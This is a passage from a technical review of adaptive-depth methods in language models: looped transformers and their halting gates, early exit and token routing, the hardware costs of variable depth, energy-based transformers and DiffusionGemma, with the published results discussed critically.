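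A settled state means that further rounds won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Confidence can also be misleading. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that adding strong noise to Ouro's starting state made the models' next-token predictions more confident in every round and made them settle earlier, although noise contains no information about the question.

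Settling also does not determine which answer a network finds when several are valid. In *Best-of-Depth*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no two linked points matched. They trained it so that any one of its 16 rounds could produce the target answer. By round 16 the model had found a valid colouring for nearly every test graph, but it kept finding new ones, and by round 64 it had found 72% of all valid colourings. The later rounds are wasted if someone needs only one solution, but a model that had settled on one would not have found the others.

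### Whether gates learn difficulty

In PonderNet and Ouro, a learned gate determines both when the network stops and, during training, how much each round's error counts. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) separated these two functions in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They trained small looped transformers with up to six rounds on arithmetic with remainders, using expressions of one to ten operations so that difficulty was easy to measure.

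Some of the networks had a gate. Others had no gate, and each round's error had a preset weight, either equal for all rounds or larger for early ones. After training, the researchers gave the second group simple stopping rules. One was to stop when the gap between the scores of the top two answers passed a threshold, which they chose on separate data. Another was to run the same number of rounds for every problem. The table gives the average number of rounds needed to reach each level of accuracy:

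| Weights on the rounds in training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset, equal | Same number for all | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| Preset, equal | Gap between top answers | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Set by the gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Preset, larger for early rounds | Same number for all | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Preset, larger for early rounds | Gap between top answers | 1.38 | 1.50 |
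| Set by the gate, geometric prior | Gate | 2.80 | Not reached |

The simple confidence rule roughly halved the number of rounds. At 95% accuracy, the gates did no better than giving every problem the same number of rounds in a network with preset weights. Replacing the simple gate with a larger one didn't close the gap.

The gates had learned something about difficulty, since they were more likely to stop late on harder expressions. But the networks trained with them gave worse answers at each round. One was only 76% accurate after all six rounds, while a network with preset weights reached 100%. Popescu and colleagues confirmed this by freezing networks and fitting new gates to them. The new gates worked well on the network with preset weights but did not improve the one that had trained with a gate.

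In the same experiments, waiting for the state to settle was a slow way to decide when to stop. In one network, a rule that stopped when the state no longer changed used 5.8 of the six rounds, while a confidence rule used 1.26 and got every answer right. The state evidently kept changing long after the answer was correct.

The results on Ouro itself were more even. Across two model sizes and six multiple-choice benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than Ouro's gate in five of the 12 comparisons, used fewer rounds in seven, and did both in three. Most of the differences in accuracy were under one percentage point.

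Multiple-choice questions reveal little about how a gate treats each token of a long answer, which *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) examines directly. Nearly all of Ouro's tokens stopped after two or three rounds, depending on the threshold, and none after one. Most stopped at the same round as the token before. Mishra and colleagues conclude that using the gate is much like presetting a lower number of rounds.

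The Ouro paper's own scores suggest a slightly more favourable view of the gate. On six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, the 2.6-billion-weight reasoning version of Ouro averaged 48.9% with two rounds for every token and 61.8% with three. When the gate controlled the number of rounds, using 2.3 on average, the model scored 58.5%, compared with about 53% on a straight line between the two fixed settings. The gate therefore seems to send some of the right tokens on to a third round. When the gate used an average of three rounds, however, the model scored 62.0%, practically the same as with three rounds for every token.

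Mishra and colleagues blame the entropy term, which rewards spreading each token's probability over all four rounds. If the gate assigns a comma to one round and a digit to four, both with certainty, both tokens lose the reward, even though their combined probability is well spread. The researchers therefore applied the term to the probabilities averaged over a whole batch of tokens. In models with 160 million weights, the gates then made confident choices that differed widely between tokens. In the few samples they inspected, the tokens that stopped early were easy ones such as commas and spaces. They have not tried the change on a model of Ouro's size.

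## Skipping layers, and the cost of variable depth on hardware

A looped model gives a token more computation by repeating layers. Other designs start from an ordinary stack of layers and let easy tokens skip some of them, either by stopping before the last layer (early exit) or by bypassing individual layers (routing). Both methods can remove a large share of the FLOPs, but they often reduce running time by much less.

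### Early exit

Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, let a translation model predict the next word after each of its six decoder blocks, not just the last. The version that did best on a small German–English task uses a classifier to decide after each block whether to stop. The classifier is trained to stop at the earliest block where the model picks the right word. If no block does, it is trained to stop at the first, so that the model uses little computation on words it would get wrong anyway.

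On that task, the model averaged 1.42 blocks per token, 76% fewer than an ordinary six-block model, and translated about as well. Adapting the depth accounts for only part of that reduction, because the task evidently needed little depth: a model trained to give an output at every block also matched the six-block model when it stopped at the third block for every token. On English–French, which had about 200 times as many training sentences, the adaptive model needed 2.40 blocks on average to match the ordinary one.

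Skipping blocks reduces FLOPs by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of blocks run. The model still computes a token's key-value cache entries in the blocks that token skips, because later tokens may need to attend to it there. By the paper's formulas, this takes roughly a seventh of the computation of a full block, so running 76% fewer blocks reduces computation in the blocks by about 65%.

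Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), tested three measures of confidence in an eight-layer decoder: the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, the similarity between the states after two successive layers, and the output of a trained classifier. The model skips the remaining layers when the chosen measure reaches a threshold. The threshold falls as the text grows, because an early mistake can affect more of what follows.

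CALM also guarantees a level of quality. The user sets a tolerance δ, and calibration picks a threshold that, with at least 95% probability, keeps the average difference between the early-exit output and the full model's output within δ. The researchers start with a strict threshold and relax it step by step. At each step they run the model on n sample prompts, measure the average difference d, and calculate, in the simplest version,

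p = exp(−2n × (δ − d)²)

for d below δ. They stop relaxing the threshold when p exceeds 0.05. With 500 prompts and a tolerance of 0.25, a measured difference of 0.18 passes (p = 0.007), but 0.20 fails (p = 0.08) because the sample is too small to rule out bad luck. The guarantee covers the average over similar prompts, so an individual answer can still be much worse than the full model's.

A second version limits the loss of quality relative to human-written answers. With a permitted loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

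| Task and confidence measure | Average layers, of 8 | Decoder FLOPs per token, relative to full model | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, gap between top tokens | 1.73 | 2.0 | 3.53× |
| News summaries, classifier | 2.30 | 0.8 | 2.09× |
| Short answers, gap between top tokens | 1.65 | 0.32 | 1.63× |

The fastest method doubled the FLOPs because calculating the gap means scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer, though this scoring can run in parallel with the next layer. On short answers, the decoder did less than a third of the usual arithmetic, but most of the time was spent processing the question, which early exit doesn't speed up.

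These were small models, and *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) suggests by its title that newer ones gain less.

### Routing tokens around layers

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, let tokens skip a block and rejoin the stack above it. A router gives each token's state x a score r, and the block processes only the k tokens with the highest scores:

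new x = x + r × f(x) for the top k tokens

new x = x for the rest

Here f is the block's attention and feed-forward computation, with attention only among the chosen tokens. Multiplying by r lets ordinary training adjust the router. The best version routed tokens at every other block and processed 256 of the 2,048 tokens there, or 12.5%. Comparing tokens in such a block takes 1/64 of the usual computation.

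One model with 220 million weights slightly outperformed the best ordinary model with the same training budget, and each training step was over 60% faster. Choosing tokens at random gave much worse results, so the router had learned to make useful choices. In a preliminary analysis, the model's predictions tended to be less certain for tokens that went through more blocks.

Because k is set in advance, the total computation is known before the model processes the text. In training, a page of algebra therefore gets the same total computation as a page of small talk, and the router can only divide it among the tokens on the page.

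Picking the top k tokens creates a problem when the model generates text, because a token's rank depends on tokens that don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict from the current token alone whether that token would be in the top k. These predictions were at least 97% accurate, and quality hardly fell.

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, applied routing to a looped model. In the three-round version, every token gets the first round, two-thirds get a second and one-third get a third. They compared several versions at equal training computation, using average accuracy on six benchmarks:

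| Model | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 42.3% |
| Two rounds for every token | 167 million | 42.6% |
| Up to two rounds, routed | 167 million | 43.1% |
| Up to three rounds, routed | 118 million | 42.6% |
| Up to three rounds, each token assigned separately | 118 million | 40.0% |

Routing added only half a point to the plain two-round loop. Assigning each token its own number of rounds, without fixed quotas, did worst, although this is the closest of these methods to true adaptive computation. Trained on the same amount of text, the two-round routed model used 25% fewer FLOPs than the ordinary transformer but took only 19% less time.

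Bae and colleagues conclude from a sample text that more important tokens get more rounds. In that sample, words such as "Drugs" got three rounds, but "and" and line breaks got two, more than many ordinary words. The sample is therefore weak evidence that the router gives harder tokens more rounds.

None of these designs gives a hard token more computation than the full stack provides. If a prediction needs 50 serial layers and the network has 40, letting easy tokens such as commas exit at layer 10 doesn't help. Hard tokens benefit only indirectly, because a designer can use the saved computation to run a larger network. Raposo and colleagues found that the best routed model for a given training budget used as many FLOPs per pass as the best ordinary one and had more weights. They also found extra depth was a better use of those FLOPs than extra width.

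### Why fixed depth became the norm

In training, each layer can process thousands of tokens in one large matrix multiplication, which runs fastest when the software knows the matrix sizes in advance. If the number of tokens reaching each layer varies, the software often reserves space for the worst case and fills the unused part with dummy numbers. Processing these dummy numbers cancels out the computation saved by skipping layers.

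When a model generates text for many users, the software processes their next tokens together in a batch. Suppose a 40-layer model has a batch of four tokens that need 10, 10, 20 and 40 layers:

| Rule | Layers run in sequence | Token-layers computed | Tokens cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| Each token stops separately | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| All stop when every token is ready | 40 | 160 | 0 |
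| All stop when more than half are ready | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| All stop when any token is ready | 10 | 40 | 2 |

Letting each token stop separately halves the arithmetic, but the batch still takes 40 layers to finish. The later layers don't run much faster with fewer tokens, because in small batches the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it must fetch a layer's weights whether it processes one token or four.

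Larger batches are less likely to finish early. If each token independently has a 75% chance of being ready by layer 20, all the tokens in a batch of four are ready by then 32% of the time, but all the tokens in a batch of 32 are ready only about once in 10,000 steps.

*Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) compares the three group rules on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, trained for early exit. Stopping the batch when any token was ready, or when more than half were, lost most of the model's accuracy. Waiting for every token kept the accuracy, but the batch almost never stopped early and throughput was no higher than without early exit.

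Looped models can avoid much of this waiting. Every round uses the same weights, so a token in its first round can share a batch with one in its third, and a new token can take the place of one that stops. Bae and colleagues' four-round model used this method to generate up to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as an ordinary transformer, although its benchmark average was slightly lower (41.6% versus 42.3%).

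### Gaps in the key-value cache

A token that leaves at layer 10 has no key-value entries in layers 11 to 40. A later token that reaches layer 30 then has nothing to attend to at that position. *River-LLM* (2026) calls this the fundamental challenge that distinguishes early exit in language models from early exit in other networks. The usual remedies all have drawbacks:

| Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|
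| Copy the token's last state upwards and compute the missing entries from it | The processor must still fetch the skipped layers' weights |
| Run the skipped layers later, if another token needs them | Some of the saved work comes back |
| Hide the token from layers it didn't reach | Predictions get worse, and later tokens may need more layers |
| Never let a token go deeper than the one before it | A hard token late in the text can't use the full stack |

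Copying states can work well. Schuster and colleagues tested it with an ideal rule that stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the full model's. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its summaries scored 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model. But the score fell to 23.02 when they copied the finished cache entries instead of computing new ones with each layer's own weights. *FlexEE* (2026) keeps the exit state but doesn't update the later layers' caches, so the software doesn't have to load those layers.

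Mishra and colleagues point out that Ouro's published code runs all four rounds for every token, even after the exit gate has picked an earlier round. This avoids gaps in the key-value cache, but it means the gate saves no computation. Their alternative stores cache entries only for the rounds each token ran, and batches tokens from different rounds together.

A looped model can also share cache entries between rounds. If its state has nearly stopped changing, successive rounds produce similar entries, so keeping only the last set loses little. Huang and colleagues did this with a 1.6-billion-weight model trained on varying numbers of rounds. With a cache one-third of the usual size, it matched the benchmark average of a model trained at fixed depth with a full cache.

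### Drafting with one round and checking with all of them

Several systems from late 2026 make looped models faster without reducing the depth of any token. They use speculative decoding, in which a fast drafter guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in parallel. The software keeps the guesses before the first mistake and replaces the mistake with the full model's choice. The output is the same as if the full model had generated the tokens one at a time.

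A looped model can draft tokens with one round of its loop, which already uses all the weights in the loop. In *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), the check can continue from the draft's internal state instead of starting again. In *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), one round drafts a whole block of tokens at once, which requires some extra training but doesn't change the weights that do the checking.

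Suppose a four-round model drafts seven tokens in one round and checks them in four. If it accepts four guesses and corrects the fifth, it produces five tokens in five sequential rounds instead of the usual 20, which takes about a quarter of the time. But both stages process eight positions, the seven drafted tokens plus the latest token already written, so the total is 8 × 5 = 40 token-rounds, twice the arithmetic of normal generation.

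*LoopD* (Liu, 2026) saves more time by drafting new tokens while deeper rounds check earlier ones. On Ouro-1.4B, this made generation up to 5.76 times faster with identical output and cut sequential rounds per token by a factor of up to 8.7. Ouro normally runs four rounds per token, so in the best case each token adds less than half a round of waiting. Predictable text is generated faster because more drafted tokens pass the check, but every accepted token still gets the full four rounds.

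The extra arithmetic adds little time when the processor would otherwise wait for memory. Large batches leave less idle capacity, so checking bad guesses delays other users' tokens. Suleymanzade and colleagues therefore check only the most promising guesses when the batch is large.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method that compares the last round's prediction with an earlier round's to choose a better token. This improved accuracy enough for several looped models to match their original results with half the rounds, using 22.5% to 48.2% fewer FLOPs. All tokens skip the same rounds, so one slow token doesn't delay the rest of its batch.

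Normally, a token's second round has to wait for the result of its first. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence in a design called U-MoLT. Each round starts from the token's original list of numbers and receives earlier results only through the cache entries of preceding tokens. After two parallel rounds over the prompt, each new token needs only one pass. Even the lower layers can use the looped layers' final output for earlier tokens, which an ordinary transformer doesn't allow.

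A version of U-MoLT with about 113 million weights took 996.6 milliseconds to read a 4,096-token prompt and write 64 tokens, compared with 1,000.6 milliseconds for a similar model without a loop. A version with 700 million weights averaged 2.5 points higher than its unlooped counterpart on ten tasks. *MoLT(Mixture-of-Loops Transformer)* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, points out that training took about twice the computation and that the paper it summarizes gives no processor or batch size for the timing. The paper also doesn't report the larger models' speed, or their accuracy when each new token takes only one pass.

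## Refining each prediction by energy minimisation or denoising

Energy-based models and diffusion models usually start with a rough guess at the output, often pure noise, and improve that guess, whereas a looped transformer improves a hidden state and turns it into a prediction at the end. An energy-based model also scores each guess, so the software could use the score to decide when to stop and which of several guesses to keep.

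### Prediction as descent

An energy function E(x, y) takes an input x and a candidate output y and returns one number, which is lower when y fits x better. To make a prediction, the software starts with some y and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

y(i + 1) = y(i) − a × (gradient of E with respect to y)

The gradient measures how steeply E rises as y changes, and a is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed while the candidate changes. Suppose that for some input the energy is (y − 3)², so the best output is 3 and the gradient is 2 × (y − 3). Starting from 0 with a = 0.25 gives:

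| Step | y | Gradient | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −3 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | −1.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2.625 | −0.75 | 0.14 |

A rule that stops once the gradient is smaller than 1 in size would stop after three steps, or after two steps if the candidate started from 2. With a step size of a = 0.5, the first step lands exactly on 3, while with a = 1 a candidate that starts at 0 jumps between 0 and 6 forever.

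An energy function can have many local minima, and the descent may end in one that isn't the lowest. A small gradient therefore means only that the candidate has stopped improving. To find a better answer, the software can run several descents from different starting points and keep the result with the lowest energy. The network then acts as a verifier, scoring answers as well as producing them. This works only if training has made the energy lower for right answers than for wrong ones.

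### The Energy-Based Transformer

The best-known model of this kind is the energy-based transformer, which Gladstone and colleagues presented in a talk at ICLR 2026. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes two forerunners by Yilun Du, a co-author of the transformer paper, and colleagues. A 2022 method solved small reasoning problems by descending a learned energy function over candidate solutions, and a 2024 version added training techniques from diffusion models.

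For text, the candidate is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, and it starts out random. The transformer reads the earlier tokens together with the candidate and outputs an energy. The software then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient of the energy with respect to the candidate, adjusts the candidate to lower the energy, and repeats.

One way to train an energy function is to lower it for correct answers and raise it for wrong ones, but when the answer is a long list of numbers, there are far too many wrong answers to cover. Gladstone and colleagues instead run the descent for two or three steps, compare the final candidate with the correct token, and adjust the weights so that the descent ends closer to it. In effect, the network learns to shape the energy into a bowl around the right answer. This method requires the gradient of a gradient,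 which takes a lot of computation, though the amount grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

An ordinary transformer learns from every token of a training text in one parallel pass. This is harder when the candidate predictions are also inputs, because the model must process N candidates alongside the N real tokens, without letting any candidate attend to the token it should predict. Gladstone and colleagues let each candidate attend only to itself and to the real tokens before it. The model can then refine all the candidates in parallel, with roughly twice the computation.

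Training on short, direct descents leaves most of the energy function poorly defined, so extra steps at test time could lead anywhere. Gladstone and colleagues use three remedies. They add random noise to each step so that the descent explores more candidates, keep a replay buffer of earlier candidates so that some descents continue from where others ended, and vary the step size and the number of steps at random. They tested the remedies on Dyck Languages, a task about closing brackets in the right order. The table shows how much extra computation reduced perplexity:

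| Training | More steps | More steps and best of several candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Without noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without the replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Without a random number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Without a random step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |

The random step size matters most. Noise and the replay buffer help a little when the model can choose among candidates, but they reduce the gain from extra steps alone. A model trained without noise gets nearly as much from one candidate (17.2%) as the full version gets from several (18.7%), so using it would often save computation.

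### Faster scaling in pretraining

Gladstone and colleagues found that as the amount of training text increased, the prediction error of energy-based transformers fell up to 35% faster than that of Transformer++, a standard transformer built to the Llama 2 recipe. They found this in models with about 6 million weights, not counting the vocabulary table, and again with 49 million weights and about 131 billion tokens. When they increased the number of weights or FLOPs instead, the energy-based models' error fell only slightly faster. On video, where the models predict the next frame, it fell more than 33% faster as the models grew, but at small sizes it was higher than Transformer++'s.

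Although the models' error falls faster, Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post about the work that the models still lag behind the baseline for a given number of weights or FLOPs at the sizes tested, and would overtake it only if the trends continue. They also estimate that a model could match a transformer trained on 30 trillion tokens with fewer than 20 trillion. They appear to have subtracted 35% from 30 trillion, but a difference in slope does not give a fixed saving, because the saving depends on where the two curves start and how far they continue. The estimate also assumes the trends hold up to 30 trillion tokens, more than 200 times the largest amount of text tested.

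Comparing the models by amount of text also leaves out most of the energy-based model's training computation. Ordinary training of a model with N weights takes about 6N FLOPs per token. One descent step takes about 10N because it needs one forward pass and two backward passes, and the extra positions double this to 20N, or 3.33 times the ordinary amount. With two steps, the energy-based model uses 6.66 times as much training computation on the same text. A looped transformer can also use extra computation to learn more from the same text, so it would have been a more informative baseline. However, Gladstone and colleagues used settings tuned for ordinary transformers, which may have worsened their own model's results.

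A separate group, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026), has since trained larger energy-based language models, with up to 1.03 billion weights, in *OpenEBFM*. Each prediction has its own hidden vector. The model updates this vector with one descent step, then runs the network a second time to predict the token from it. In their tests, the largest model trained on a web collection called DCLM averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for a GPT-style model of the same depth. The GPT scores seem to come from at most 500 questions per task and the energy-based scores from the full sets, but this is unlikely to explain a five-point gap.

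This supports the claim that the approach learns more from a given amount of text, though again not from a given amount of computation. On another collection, OpenWebText, prediction error barely differed (0.93 versus 0.94 bits per byte). The models always take exactly one descent step, so they don't vary their computation.

The standard software for splitting a model across processors does not yet handle gradients of gradients efficiently, so Pu and colleagues had to fit the whole model on one graphics processor, which limited them to a billion weights. Until someone solves this, nobody can test whether the projections hold at the scale of leading models.

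### Gains from extra steps

The "29%" result comes from models that used all three remedies and gained from extra steps. They had somewhat higher prediction error, at the sizes tested, than the models in most of the scaling experiments, which used none of the remedies. Gladstone and colleagues trained them on about 33 billion tokens and give their size as about 6 million weights in the text but 49 million in a table.

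A perplexity of 100 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. A 29% reduction lowers perplexity to 71, so the typical probability of the correct token rises from 1% to 1.4%. (If performance in the paper's general formula means the reciprocal of perplexity, a 29% gain lowers perplexity only to about 78.) Neither reading implies that the model answers 29% more questions correctly.

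The standard transformer gained nothing from extra computation, because running it again on the same text gives the same probabilities. The reported gain of "29% more than the Transformer++" is therefore a 29% gain compared with no gain. A larger transformer could have used the extra computation for a chain of thought.

Gladstone and colleagues also report that their models do better on unfamiliar text. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better:

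| Text | Standard transformer | Energy-based transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Dyck Languages (brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model was worse on familiar text but better on three of the four other sets, which is promising, though it comes from a single pair of models. The benefit of extra computation also rose roughly linearly with the unfamiliarity of the text across the five sets. But Gladstone and colleagues measure unfamiliarity by dividing a model's perplexity on a set by its perplexity on training text. A set with a high ratio also has a lot of room for improvement, so five sets aren't enough to tell whether unfamiliarity or room for improvement explains the larger gains. An 18.7% gain on Dyck Languages would reduce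 the perplexity from 125 to about 102, which is still very high for a task with only a few kinds of bracket.

The gain from picking the best of five candidates grew from 4–8% to 10–14% during training. Gladstone and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the amount of text used to train Llama 3, about a thousand times more than they used, and predicted much larger gains. However, they saw the trend only on Dyck Languages, not on their other benchmarks.

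None of these experiments tests whether the model takes more steps on harder tokens, because the published procedure runs a preset number of steps for every token. Easy words such as "the" and "but" did reach low energies quickly, while the energies of "fox" and "problem" stayed high. A halting rule could use this difference, but a high energy may only mean that the next word is unpredictable, in which case more steps won't help.

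It's also unclear whether refining a token amounts to reasoning in several steps. Each descent step runs forwards and backwards through all the layers, so three steps in a six-layer model form a chain of about 36 layer computations. But only the candidate, a set of probabilities for the token, passes from one step to the next. To get from the song "Imagine" to John Lennon in one step and from Lennon to Yoko Ono in the next, the model would have to store Lennon in its probabilities for a token that should be "Yoko". The model might learn to do this in training, but lower perplexity isn't evidence that it has, because the extra steps could just make the same prediction more precise.

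### Fewer passes for image denoising

Gladstone and colleagues trained an energy-based model and a diffusion transformer, both with about 400 million weights, to remove noise from small photographs. They measured quality by the usual metric, peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for a cleaner image. At the noise level used in training, the energy-based model scored 27.3 and the diffusion transformer 26.6. At twice that level, the scores were 23.3 and 19.6.

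The claim of 99% fewer passes is based on results for the noisier images. Both models worked best when they denoised their own output two more times, which took three passes in total for the energy-based model and 300 for the diffusion transformer. Counting the energy-based model's backward passes as well, the reduction is nearer 97%.

But the quality measure depends only on the squared error, which the energy-based model learned to minimise, while the diffusion transformer learned to predict noise. A comparison with an ordinary network trained to clean an image in one pass would have better tested whether the energy helps. The energy-based model also took only one descent step each time it cleaned an image, so the result shows that it needs little computation but doesn't show that it adapts the amount to each prediction.

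The model did much worse at generating images from captions. Hundreds of photographs in the training set might match a caption about a giraffe with a long neck. The training method merges the separate low-energy regions around these photographs into one, and the model then produces a blurred image close to the photographs' average.

### Checking and predicting

Gladstone and colleagues think their models learn well because checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, it is easy to check whether a proposed path through a maze reaches the exit, but finding a path may take a long search. A network that learns to check paths should therefore work better on larger mazes than one that learns to draw paths.

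The maze example works because there is a short, exact test for a correct answer. Token prediction usually has no such test. Judging whether "fox" is a likely next word takes the same knowledge as predicting it, and confirming that 17 × 24 is 408 takes about as much arithmetic as finding the answer.

A learned score can also be wrong, and searching for low energy tends to select predictions whose energy is wrongly low. Gladstone and colleagues found that, early in training, choosing among ten candidates sometimes gave worse predictions than choosing among two, probably because a larger set is more likely to include a bad candidate with a misleadingly low energy. The problem faded with more training.

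Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, report an outside test of choosing predictions by their energy. They trained an energy-based transformer with 45 million weights and generated eight candidate sets of predictions for each of 33,000 documents. Using the first set gave a perplexity of 44.189. Choosing the set with the lowest total energy reduced this by only 0.020%, less than the 0.094% from averaging all eight. The test isn't a full replication, because they chose among whole sets rather than token by token, used familiar text and trained for about a tenth as many steps. Still, it suggests that on ordinary text the energy is a weak guide to which prediction is best.

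Sudoku suits a learned score much better. A completed board is correct exactly when no two cells in the same row, column or box contain the same digit, and only 810 pairs of cells need checking. Chen and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million weights that updates a hidden state by descending an energy, then reads the answer from that state. It solved 99.4% of the puzzles in a hard set called Sudoku-Extreme. When it ran the descent five times and kept the result with the lowest energy, it solved 99.9%, close to the accuracy of always choosing the best of the five candidates.

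To test whether the energy mattered, they replaced the descent with a directly learned update, like that of an ordinary looped model, and accuracy fell from 99.0% to 60.1%. However, they kept the rest of the design, which they had built around the energy. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, also tested a looped model without an energy. With only about 33,000 weights, it solved 99.87% of the puzzles, about as many as the energy-based network, so an energy isn't necessary for good results.

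### Stopping on puzzles

Chen and colleagues also used the energy to decide when to stop, which the original energy-based transformer did not do. Their network stops when the energy gradient falls below a threshold. An extra penalty during training encourages the network to settle when its answer is right and to keep changing its answer when it is wrong. Without this penalty or any other control on stopping, the network solved only 45% of the puzzles. With the penalty, stopping early used 10.8 times less computation than running a preset number of steps, with no loss of accuracy.

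This saving came mostly from a preset limit that was too high for nearly every puzzle, rather than from good allocation. When Hoover and colleagues retrained the network and grouped 10,000 puzzles by difficulty, its median computation stayed between 330 and 420 billion FLOPs in every group, close to the least it could use. The stopping rule therefore barely separated easy puzzles from hard ones.

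For comparison, Hoover and colleagues built a far simpler model from an energy function that John Hopfield and David Tank proposed in the 1980s. The energy is the sum of a learned term for each pair of cells, which depends on the two cells' digits. After 42 milliseconds of training, the model had learned to penalise equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs that Sudoku's rules require to differ. To solve a puzzle, it changes one cell at a time until the energy is about as low as that of a correct board from training.

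This model solved 99.996% of the puzzles and never stopped on a wrong board. Its median computation rose 22-fold from the easiest group to the hardest. It is the clearest example of using an energy both to check an answer and to decide when to stop. This works because the energy can represent the puzzle's rules exactly, as 810 pairs of cells that must differ, whereas ordinary language has no comparable list of rules.

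It also makes the earlier Sudoku results less impressive. Hoover and colleagues solved every test puzzle with a version whose only cost term they set by hand, and they warn against using such puzzles to predict how well a method will scale. Zhao and Tang likewise built an energy from the rules of mazes. It let a looped model stop after an average of 7.6 rounds out of 64 and still solve 99.6% of the mazes, but a person had to supply the rules, and the model stopped on all the mazes in a batch at the same time.

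Chen and colleagues also tried to stop training from merging several valid answers into one, the problem behind the blurred giraffes. They run several descents for each puzzle and train only the one closest to a valid solution, so that different descents can lead to different solutions. For the puzzle of placing ten queens on a ten-by-ten board so that none attacks another, they report finding 92.0% of the distinct solutions, compared with 57.5% for the best earlier model. But Hoover and colleagues scored both models with the same program and got 92.5% and 92.9%, so most of the apparent improvement seems to come from a difference in scoring.

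### Diffusion and DiffusionGemma

A diffusion model turns noise into an output step by step. It is trained to predict the noise added to clean examples. Gladstone and colleagues point out that this predicted noise plays the same role as the gradient of an energy. The prediction therefore shows how to improve a sample, but the model has no quick way to tell which of two samples is better.

They also argue that a diffusion model follows a fixed schedule, so it cannot easily stop early or run longer. But Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a 2026 text diffusion model adapted from the 26-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, can stop early. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

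The model writes 256 tokens at a time on a "canvas", which it first fills with random tokens. In each step, every position attends to every other, including later ones, and the model computes probabilities for all 256 tokens. The software keeps the tokens predicted with high confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. It also passes on a weighted blend of the likely tokens at each position, so the next step can take several options into account. The canvas is finished when the probabilities show little uncertainty and the predictions have stopped changing.

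DiffusionGemma may take up to 48 steps per 256-token canvas but usually takes 12 to 16. Writing 256 tokens one at a time would take 256 sequential passes, so using 16 steps greatly reduces waiting time. However, each step processes all 256 positions, so 16 steps take 4,096 token computations instead of 256. The model also has fewer serial steps in which to compute an answer before it finishes the canvas.

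The model's halting rule considers both how confident the predictions are and whether they have stopped changing, two signals that looped models also use. The rule applies to the whole canvas, so even a comma gets as many steps as the hardest word on the canvas. The number of steps usually ranges from 12 to 16, but that range alone doesn't show that harder text gets more steps.

The model also seems to do little reasoning during the extra steps. Engels and colleagues looked at the most likely tokens partway through and found that most were guesses at the final text rather than intermediate results. This fits Yuxi Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument that further denoising makes an answer more precise without letting the model solve a harder class of problem. However, Engels and colleagues also found some more unusual reasoning within a canvas. The many passes between finished texts also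 increase the opaque serial depth, unless a person can read the intermediate guesses. For longer arguments, DiffusionGemma can still write out a chain of thought over several canvases, each building on the finished text of the earlier ones.

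## Solving harder puzzles than those in training by running longer

Extra steps can extend a network's chain of reasoning or only refine its answer. One test is to train the network on small problems, run it for more steps than in training, and see whether it solves larger ones.

### From small mazes to large ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested this with networks that repeat a block of four layers. In one task, prefix sums, the input is a string of bits, and each output bit records whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so 1011 becomes 1101. The networks trained on 32-bit strings. On 40-bit strings, looped networks of 40 to 48 layers got 25–35% right, and ordinary networks of the same depth got 22–25%. With more repeats of the block, the looped networks solved over 90%. Other looped networks, trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 repeats, solved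 about half of a set of 13×13 mazes, and over 70% with five more repeats.

Running the early networks for much longer ruined their answers. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this overthinking, meaning that answers get worse, not just that computation is wasted. The networks received the problem only once, at the start, so every round had to preserve it along with the partial solution. Small errors built up until the networks no longer retained the problem. They scored 0% on 512-bit strings.

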